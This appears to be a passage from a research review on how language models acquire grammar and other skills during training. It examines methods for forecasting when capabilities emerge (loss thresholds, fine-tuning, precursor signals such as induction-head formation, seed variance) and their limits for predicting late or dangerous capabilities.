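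Most of the change in features happened while the models were learning agreement or afterwards. Pythia's accuracy on agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens and then stayed level, while its features kept changing. OLMo's accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its internal activity was still shifting at 3 trillion. A change in features therefore does not reliably predict a rise in accuracy.

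In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features shared across languages replaced some that were initially specific to one language. By the end of training, the model used many of the same features for agreement in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with those languages.

Bayazit and colleagues could easily have missed early signs of change because they compared only two or three checkpoints at a time and chose them partly because accuracy or internal activity had changed sharply there. People labelled the features by hand, and early features were harder to interpret, which could make the shift towards abstract grammar look neater than it was.

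A crosscoder that covers every checkpoint would give finer timing. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes one that builds on work by Xuyang Ge and colleagues. Each feature keeps the same index throughout training but can change direction and strength, so researchers can plot when it appears and fades. Plotting a feature's strength alongside accuracy on a grammatical test would show which rises first.

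### Breakthroughs that average loss hides

A smooth loss curve can hide sudden learning. If a model learns 100 skills at different times, and each abruptly lowers the average loss by 0.01, the curve looks like a gentle slope. Changes can also cancel out, as Bunzeck and Zarrieß found for subject–verb agreement.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for uncovering such changes. POLCA calculates how much of each change in the loss on an individual example comes from the parameters moving in a particular direction. It then groups examples whose curves for that direction have similar shapes.

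Some of the groups were grammatical. One contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and its curve changed suddenly. Another contained appositives, phrases that rename a noun, such as "my neighbour, a retired nurse". Its curve moved in the opposite direction from the curve for a group of similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. When the researchers grouped examples by their ordinary loss instead, they found sudden changes only very early in training.

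These breakthroughs are not the same as acquiring a skill. The ordinary loss of these groups fell smoothly, so movement in other directions must have partly offset or blurred a sudden gain from movement in one direction, and the model's predictions need not have improved suddenly. The method also groups examples by their whole curves, so it finds breakthroughs only after they have happened.

The result suggests that sudden changes are more common than loss curves indicate, which supports developmental interpretability's focus on transitions. But it also makes one of the failures described in the programme's founding statement more likely, because frequent transitions would make it hard to tell which ones matter.

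### Which signals come before a skill

| Signal | When it changes | Evidence of a causal role |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic attention in BERT | Before grammatical accuracy | Penalising it lowers accuracy |
| Links between future induction heads | Before the model makes better use of context | None from changing the links themselves |
| Induction heads | At the same time as better use of context | Making them easier to form brings the improvement forward |
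| Local learning coefficient | Across stages that roughly coincide with other changes | None |
| Agreement features in Pythia | During the rise in accuracy and long after it | Estimated effect of switching them off |
| POLCA breakthroughs | While the ordinary loss changes smoothly | None |

Two cases outside grammar also suggest that structure can form before a skill appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues, who found that circuits for recalling facts formed while factual accuracy was flat, and that accuracy then rose quickly. In the other case, called grokking, a small model memorises its training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a model learning a form of addition and found that the circuit for the general solution grew steadily during the long period when accuracy on new problems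 barely moved.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what to measure by analysing the finished circuit, then applied the measure to earlier checkpoints. The measure could help track a second training run if the new model forms the same circuit, but it was not available during the first.

Syntactic attention has the advantage that researchers can calculate it from a standard grammatical analysis without waiting for a finished model. It would give only a short warning, however, because both of BERT's jumps fell within about 10,000 steps. The formula for dating a jump requires a score from after it, so with a Δ of 5,000 steps, half of that period would have passed before anyone could confirm the first jump.

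## Tests of forecasting: whether a known order predicts when skills appear

The order in which earlier models learned a set of skills helps predict which ones a new model will learn late, but not the point in training at which each will appear. Other methods do predict that point, using a model's loss, fine-tuning or an early internal signal. Researchers have mostly checked these methods against results they already had. The clearest exception is a 2026 test of one simple skill in very small models.

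### Three kinds of forecast

A forecast about training can answer three different questions:

- Which skill will the model learn next?
- After how much training, or at what loss, will it learn a particular skill?
- Will a skill that no model has shown yet appear at all?

Suppose model A has finished training and model B is still training. The table shows how many billion tokens each needed to learn three skills.

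| Skill | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 4 |
| Y | 10 | 20 |
| Z | 50 | Not yet |

If model A learns skill Y at 10 billion training tokens and skill Z at 50 billion, and model B learns Y at 20 billion, then A's order predicts only that B will learn Z some time after 20 billion tokens. Both 21 billion and 2 trillion would fit. Predicting a specific point requires a further assumption. If B needs twice as many tokens as A to learn each skill, it will learn Z at 100 billion. If the gap between Y and Z is always 40 billion tokens, it will learn Z at 60 billion.

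B's first two skills favour the proportional rule, because both took exactly twice as long as in A. But two skills are little evidence for a forecast that reaches five times further into training. Widely spaced checkpoints could also hide the pattern. If checkpoints were saved every 20 billion tokens, X and Y would both first appear at 20 billion in both models. A and B would then seem to learn equally fast, and the forecast for Z in B would be 60 billion, the first checkpoint at which A has it.

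Neither rule applies to a skill that A never learned.

### The implicit curriculum

Liu and colleagues tested whether models learn skills in the same order, using a much wider range of skills than grammar. Their implicit curriculum hypothesis is that models learn skills in a stable order, even though nobody arranges the training text, and learn simple skills before the skills built from them.

The researchers wrote 91 tasks. The 53 simple ones include copying a string, forming a plural, translating a word, naming a country's capital and solving short logic problems. The other 38 are composites that combine simple operations. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires both adding -ing and capitalizing the letters. A task counted as having emerged at the first checkpoint where more than 80% of the model's answers exactly matched the correct ones.

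Copying and easy questions about pronouns came first, followed by changes of case, word forms, translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally the harder and composite tasks. The rank correlation between two models' orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. The paper's text mentions nine models, but the table behind this average lists ten (45 pairs). An appendix with nine models (36 pairs) gives an average of 0.79 when scores must stay above 80% for three consecutive checkpoints.

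A rank correlation of 0.81 means, roughly, that two tasks picked at random come in the same order in both models about four times in five. Tasks close together in the order will swap places more often than the average pair. The order is therefore more useful for separating early skills from late ones than for predicting which skill comes next.

Part of the agreement may come from tasks the models never learned, because the researchers tied all tasks that had not emerged by the end of training for last place. If 30 of 100 tasks never emerged in either of two models, and the models learned the other 70 in unrelated orders, the rank correlation would still be about 0.65. Recalculating the correlations with only the tasks that emerged in both models would show how much of the 0.81 reflects a shared order of learning.

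This could also help explain why the agreement depends on the threshold. When a task counted as learned at 80% of the model's own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50, and for one pair of models it was 0.08. Relative thresholds can make weak skills appear to be learned early, as in the grammar studies. They also assign learning dates to many tasks that would otherwise tie for last place, which removes the agreement those ties create, as in the example.

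The evidence that parts come before composites is also mixed. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 it came before one part, and in 3 it came before both. If a composite and its two parts emerged in random order, the composite would come last only a third of the time, so parts clearly tend to come first. But the rule would have given the wrong forecast in 22 cases, or 29%.

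The tendency of composite skills to appear after their parts doesn't show that a model has to learn the parts first. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time. If the threshold for learning a skill is 80% accuracy, the model counts as having learned both parts but not the composite, even if it improved at all three together.

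All three cases in which the composite appeared before both of its parts involve finding a first letter. The paper's example for the simple first-letter task is a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use single words. The simple task may have appeared later only because its items were harder.

### Predicting the curve of a held-out task

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict a model's accuracy on a composite task throughout training, without using its scores on that task. They used function vectors, which summarise a model's internal activity while it performs a task. If two tasks have similar vectors, the model probably uses similar computations for both, so it may learn them at similar times.

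The method predicts a held-out task's accuracy from the accuracies of the other tasks:

predicted accuracy at *t* = *w*₁ × accuracy of task 1 at *t* + *w*₂ × accuracy of task 2 at *t* + …

where *t* is a point in training and the weights *w* depend on how similar the tasks' vectors are. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for making the -ing form and 0.5 for capital letters, and the model scores 60% and 90% on them. The prediction for the composite is 0.4 × 60 + 0.5 × 90 = 69%.

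Across nine models, the average *R*², the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, was between 0.68 and 0.84. This measure ignores errors of level and scale. If the actual scores on a task were 30%, 60% and 90%, a prediction of 10%, 20% and 30% would have a perfect *R*² despite being wrong by 40 points on average. The average error, which ranged from 7 to 20 points, is more informative.

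Predicting from simple tasks alone increased the average error by 13.5 points. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the error rose from 10 to 24 points even though *R*² improved from 0.84 to 0.86. The predictions therefore matched the shape of the curve but not its height. Composites seem to share something that their parts lack, so the method works best when researchers already have scores for other composites.

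The formula predicts a task's accuracy from the other tasks' scores at the same point in training, so predicting accuracy at 500 billion tokens requires a model that has already trained on 500 billion tokens. The method could save researchers the effort of testing a task, but it doesn't forecast accuracy later in training.

Information from later in training also enters the predictions through the methods used. The researchers smoothed each curve using neighbouring checkpoints, including later ones. They calculated each function vector only from prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the model must already sometimes succeed at the held-out task. The paper does not state which checkpoint the vectors come from. If it was a late one, the predictions for early training depend on what the model learned afterwards.

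The researchers also dropped tasks whose accuracy hardly changed, mostly ones that involve spelling a word backwards, and predicted 26 of the 38 composites. In a real forecast, nobody would know in advance which tasks to drop. A fairer test would calculate the vectors at an early checkpoint, fit the weights using only earlier scores, and predict scores at a later checkpoint. But a model that cannot yet do a task gives no correct answers from which to calculate a vector.

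### Forecasts from training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, measured training progress by loss instead of tokens. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and tested their checkpoints on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss scored about the same on a task, whatever their size.

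On eight of the tasks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and school mathematics in both languages, models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, a perplexity of about 9. Du and colleagues describe such skills with a threshold η:

performance above chance = *f*(loss) if loss < η, and 0 otherwise

where *f* rises as the loss falls. Developers can usually predict the loss of a planned model well, so a known threshold gives a date for the skill.

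Loss falls more and more slowly during training, so a small change in the threshold can move the date a lot. Suppose a model's loss follows the made-up curve 1.8 + 4/*T*^0.4, where *T* is the number of tokens in billions.

| Loss at which the skill appears | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 2.3 | 181 billion |
| 2.2 | 316 billion |
| 2.1 | 649 billion |

An error of 0.1 in the threshold can therefore double the date.

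The larger problem is finding the threshold. Models with a loss above 2.2 all scored at chance on the exam questions, so researchers could not use their scores to predict where improvement would begin. They found the threshold from models that had already crossed it. Du and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from models with higher loss cannot predict every ability. They also warn that losses are not directly comparable between models that train on different text or split it into tokens differently.

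Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found a much weaker link between loss and skill. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

The results also depended on the details of the test. Measuring loss on code instead of web text changed which of two training datasets seemed better for a question-answering task. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one research group's models but improved steadily in another's.

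The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Du and colleagues kept the training text and model design fixed, while Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on different collections of text. Lourie and colleagues also count a sudden jump as unpredictable, although such a jump fits the threshold formula. Loss is therefore most useful for predicting when a known skill will appear in a new model that closely resembles the old ones.

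### Forecasts from fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to estimate how capable a model must be to score above chance on a task, before any model does so. They used fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of one task. A model that scores at chance when prompted may do better after fine-tuning, and with more examples, weaker models can improve too. The researchers measured how this required capability fell as the number of examples grew, then extrapolated back to models without fine-tuning.

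They described accuracy with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

accuracy = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*

*B* is the score from guessing, *E* is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise, and *A* is how steeply it rises. They then modelled how *E* depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

*E* = *k* (log *D*)^α + *C*

where *k*, α and *C* come from fitting the formula to the fine-tuned models. Setting *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the forecast.

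The researchers fitted the formulas to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the forecast threshold was within 0.1 of the true one, and often much closer. On the made-up curve above, an error of 0.1 would still nearly halve or double the number of tokens.

They also measured how early the method works. For exam questions and school mathematics, it worked with models that had used about a quarter of the computation needed for the skill to appear. For CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, it needed models that had used nearly half of it.

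The CoLA result also shows how much the point at which a skill seems to appear depends on the test. None of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints had begun to rise above chance on CoLA when prompted, yet far smaller models pass many minimal pairs early in training. CoLA requires the model to answer a question about grammar, whereas a minimal pair only requires it to assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. A forecast of when models will pass one test would therefore be badly wrong for the other, although both test grammar.

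These were forecasts of known results, since the larger models already existed. The researchers also compared several versions of the formula on the same four tests. Their one forecast of an unknown result concerned difficult programming problems, on which every LLaMA 2 model scored close to zero. They predicted that if Meta trained a larger LLaMA 2 on the same data, the skill would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the largest LLaMA 2 available to them has 70 billion parameters.

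Fine-tuning comes closest to predicting whether models will develop a skill that none has shown yet. But it works only for skills that researchers have already thought to test, and they must collect examples of each one, often several hundred.

### Jumps created by the measure

Forecasting would be easier if sudden jumps in ability were an illusion. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that the jumps appear because of the measure researchers choose. As Quanta Magazine explains, they found that the number of correct digits in addition problems rises gradually with model size, even when the share of fully correct answers jumps.

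If a model's accuracy on each digit of a five-digit answer rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, and errors are independent, its accuracy on the whole answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Tracking single digits would show steady progress long before the model could add. The tasks of Liu and colleagues have the same weakness because they require the whole answer to match. This alone will tend to make longer answers emerge later.

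Smoother measures do not remove every jump. Du and colleagues tracked the probability that models gave to the correct exam answer, which also stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Snell and colleagues found the same kind of jump in two of their tests. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and French–English translation among the tasks where jumps remain after the measure changes.

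Even with a smooth measure, a forecaster has to know what score makes a model useful or dangerous. The measure is still worth recording, because forecasters can extrapolate from a score that is already rising but not from a score of zero.

### Chance differences between runs

All these methods assume that two models trained in the same way will learn the same things. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that such models sometimes learn different things, and one of their examples involves grammar.

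Researchers trained small models to turn statements into questions. To turn "The boy who can swim will sing" into a question, English speakers move the helping verb of the main clause: "Will the boy who can swim sing?" A simpler rule would move whichever helping verb comes first, which gives the ungrammatical "Can the boy who swim will sing?" All the questions in the training text fitted both rules, but other sentences favoured one or the other. They then tested the models on questions for which the two rules give different answers.

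Each version of the model was trained with 80 random seeds. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the simpler rule. If four in five models scored 100% and the rest 0%, the average would be 80%, even though no model would have scored 80%.

The average can therefore rise smoothly with model size because a growing share of models succeeds, even though each model either learns the rule or does not. The split remained when the researchers measured loss on the test questions instead of accuracy. A similar split appeared when they replaced the top layer of a half-billion-parameter language model with random values and trained it on text that included 10% exam questions. Some copies relearned how to answer in the right format, while others stayed near 0%.

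When some training runs learn a rule and others never do, the best forecast is a probability. A forecast that about 80% of runs will learn the rule could be accurate, but a single date would be wrong for every run that never learns it. Ordinary training loss may not help with the forecast, since the losses across 80 seeds formed one smooth cluster with no sign of the split.

Chance matters unusually much in the question experiment because its training text was designed to be consistent with more than one rule. The 50 Pythia runs of van der Wal and colleagues, trained on ordinary text, mostly developed alike. Chance probably matters less for agreement, which has constant examples in ordinary text, than for rules that few sentences distinguish from the alternatives.

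### Forecasts fixed in advance

Researchers who already know a result can adjust a forecast to fit it, even unintentionally. Predictions fixed beforehand often fail. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which compares finished models, the data contradicted six of ten hypotheses recorded before scoring.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) applied this approach to training. It used the formation of the previous-token head as a warning signal for copying with induction heads, which depend on that head.

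Howe first trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The skill appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The signal appeared a median of 975 steps before the skill, or about 15% of the training up to that point, and models that showed the signal earlier also learned the skill earlier. A rule based on training loss predicted the order in which the models learned the skill just as well, but only 50 steps ahead.

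Howe then fixed a rule, trained new models under conditions the rule had never covered, and scored the forecasts once.

| What was new | Forecast for when the skill appears | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition in the text | 825 to 1,125 steps after the signal | 10 of 10 |
| Different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the signal | 9 of 10 |
| Different learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the signal | 5 of 5 |

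The last row uses a ratio rather than a fixed gap because the number of steps between the signal and the skill changed with the training settings. Halving either the learning rate or the amount of text per step made the gap about 2.3 times as long. In 80 runs, however, the skill consistently appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the signal. If the signal appeared at step 5,000, the best guess for the skill would be step 5,950.

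Howe's forecast relied on the same assumption that put skill Z at 100 billion tokens in the example of models A and B, and it is the best evidence that such an assumption can work. But Howe predicted about a fifth further into training, while the forecast for Z extended five times as far. The task was also fairly easy in one respect. The first 30 models all learned the skill within 1,750 steps of each other, so always guessing the middle of that range would never have been off by more than 875 steps. Using the signal reduced this to about 150 steps.

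False alarms were a bigger problem. Howe also trained models that could not learn the skill, for example because their text contained no repetition. In the original language, the signal never appeared in these models. In another language, where looking at the previous token was useful in itself, it appeared in all ten models that would never learn to copy. Requiring an early improvement in copying as well as the signal removed these false alarms. A necessary part of a skill can therefore form for other reasons, so a warning system needs to be tested on models that never learn the skill.

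Public models offer only partial support. In OLMo 2, the signal also came before the skill. The signal was present at 1 billion tokens, and the skill had appeared by the next checkpoint, at 21 billion, but that gap is too wide to test a prediction of when the skill appears. In all five sets of Pythia checkpoints, the skill appears at about 2.1 billion tokens, so there is no variation in timing to predict.

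### From grammar to later and dangerous capabilities

Grammar is convenient for developing forecasting methods. Models learn much of it within the first few billion tokens, so researchers can repeat training with many seeds. A test only requires comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, and linguists already agree on most of the answers. However, these same features make grammar a poor guide to capabilities that appear late in training.

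One reason is that the loss curve flattens as training goes on. On the made-up curve above, an error of 0.1 in the loss at which a skill appears changes the predicted token count by less than 7% if the skill appears at 1 billion tokens. At 316 billion tokens, the same error can double the predicted count. A method that accurately predicts when agreement appears may therefore be nearly useless for a skill that appears near the end of training.

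Grammar also appears in almost every sentence of the training text. Instructions for writing malicious software are much rarer, and a model may need several abilities together to act on them. Snell and colleagues caution that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that composite tasks were much harder to predict from simple tasks alone.

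Skills such as carrying out a cyberattack are also harder to test than grammar. Scoring a minimal pair takes a fraction of a second, while testing whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack may take days and require a realistic network. Developers can't run such a test at every checkpoint, so they would have fewer data points to forecast from.

Kendiukhov proposes monitoring training for precursors of unsafe behaviour, which also requires knowing what to look for. Earlier research had already identified the precursor of induction heads, but Howe notes that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. Howe also notes that a leading developer usually has a single training run, with no comparison runs in which the capability is blocked. Without comparison runs, nobody can measure how often a warning would be false.

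Researchers could still use grammar as an easy test to rule out weak forecasting methods. Once a new model had learned its first ten BLiMP sets, they could predict when it would learn the rest from the points in training at which existing models learned each set. They could publish the predictions as ranges before testing any later checkpoint. If a method failed this test, there would be little reason to trust it to predict anything harder.
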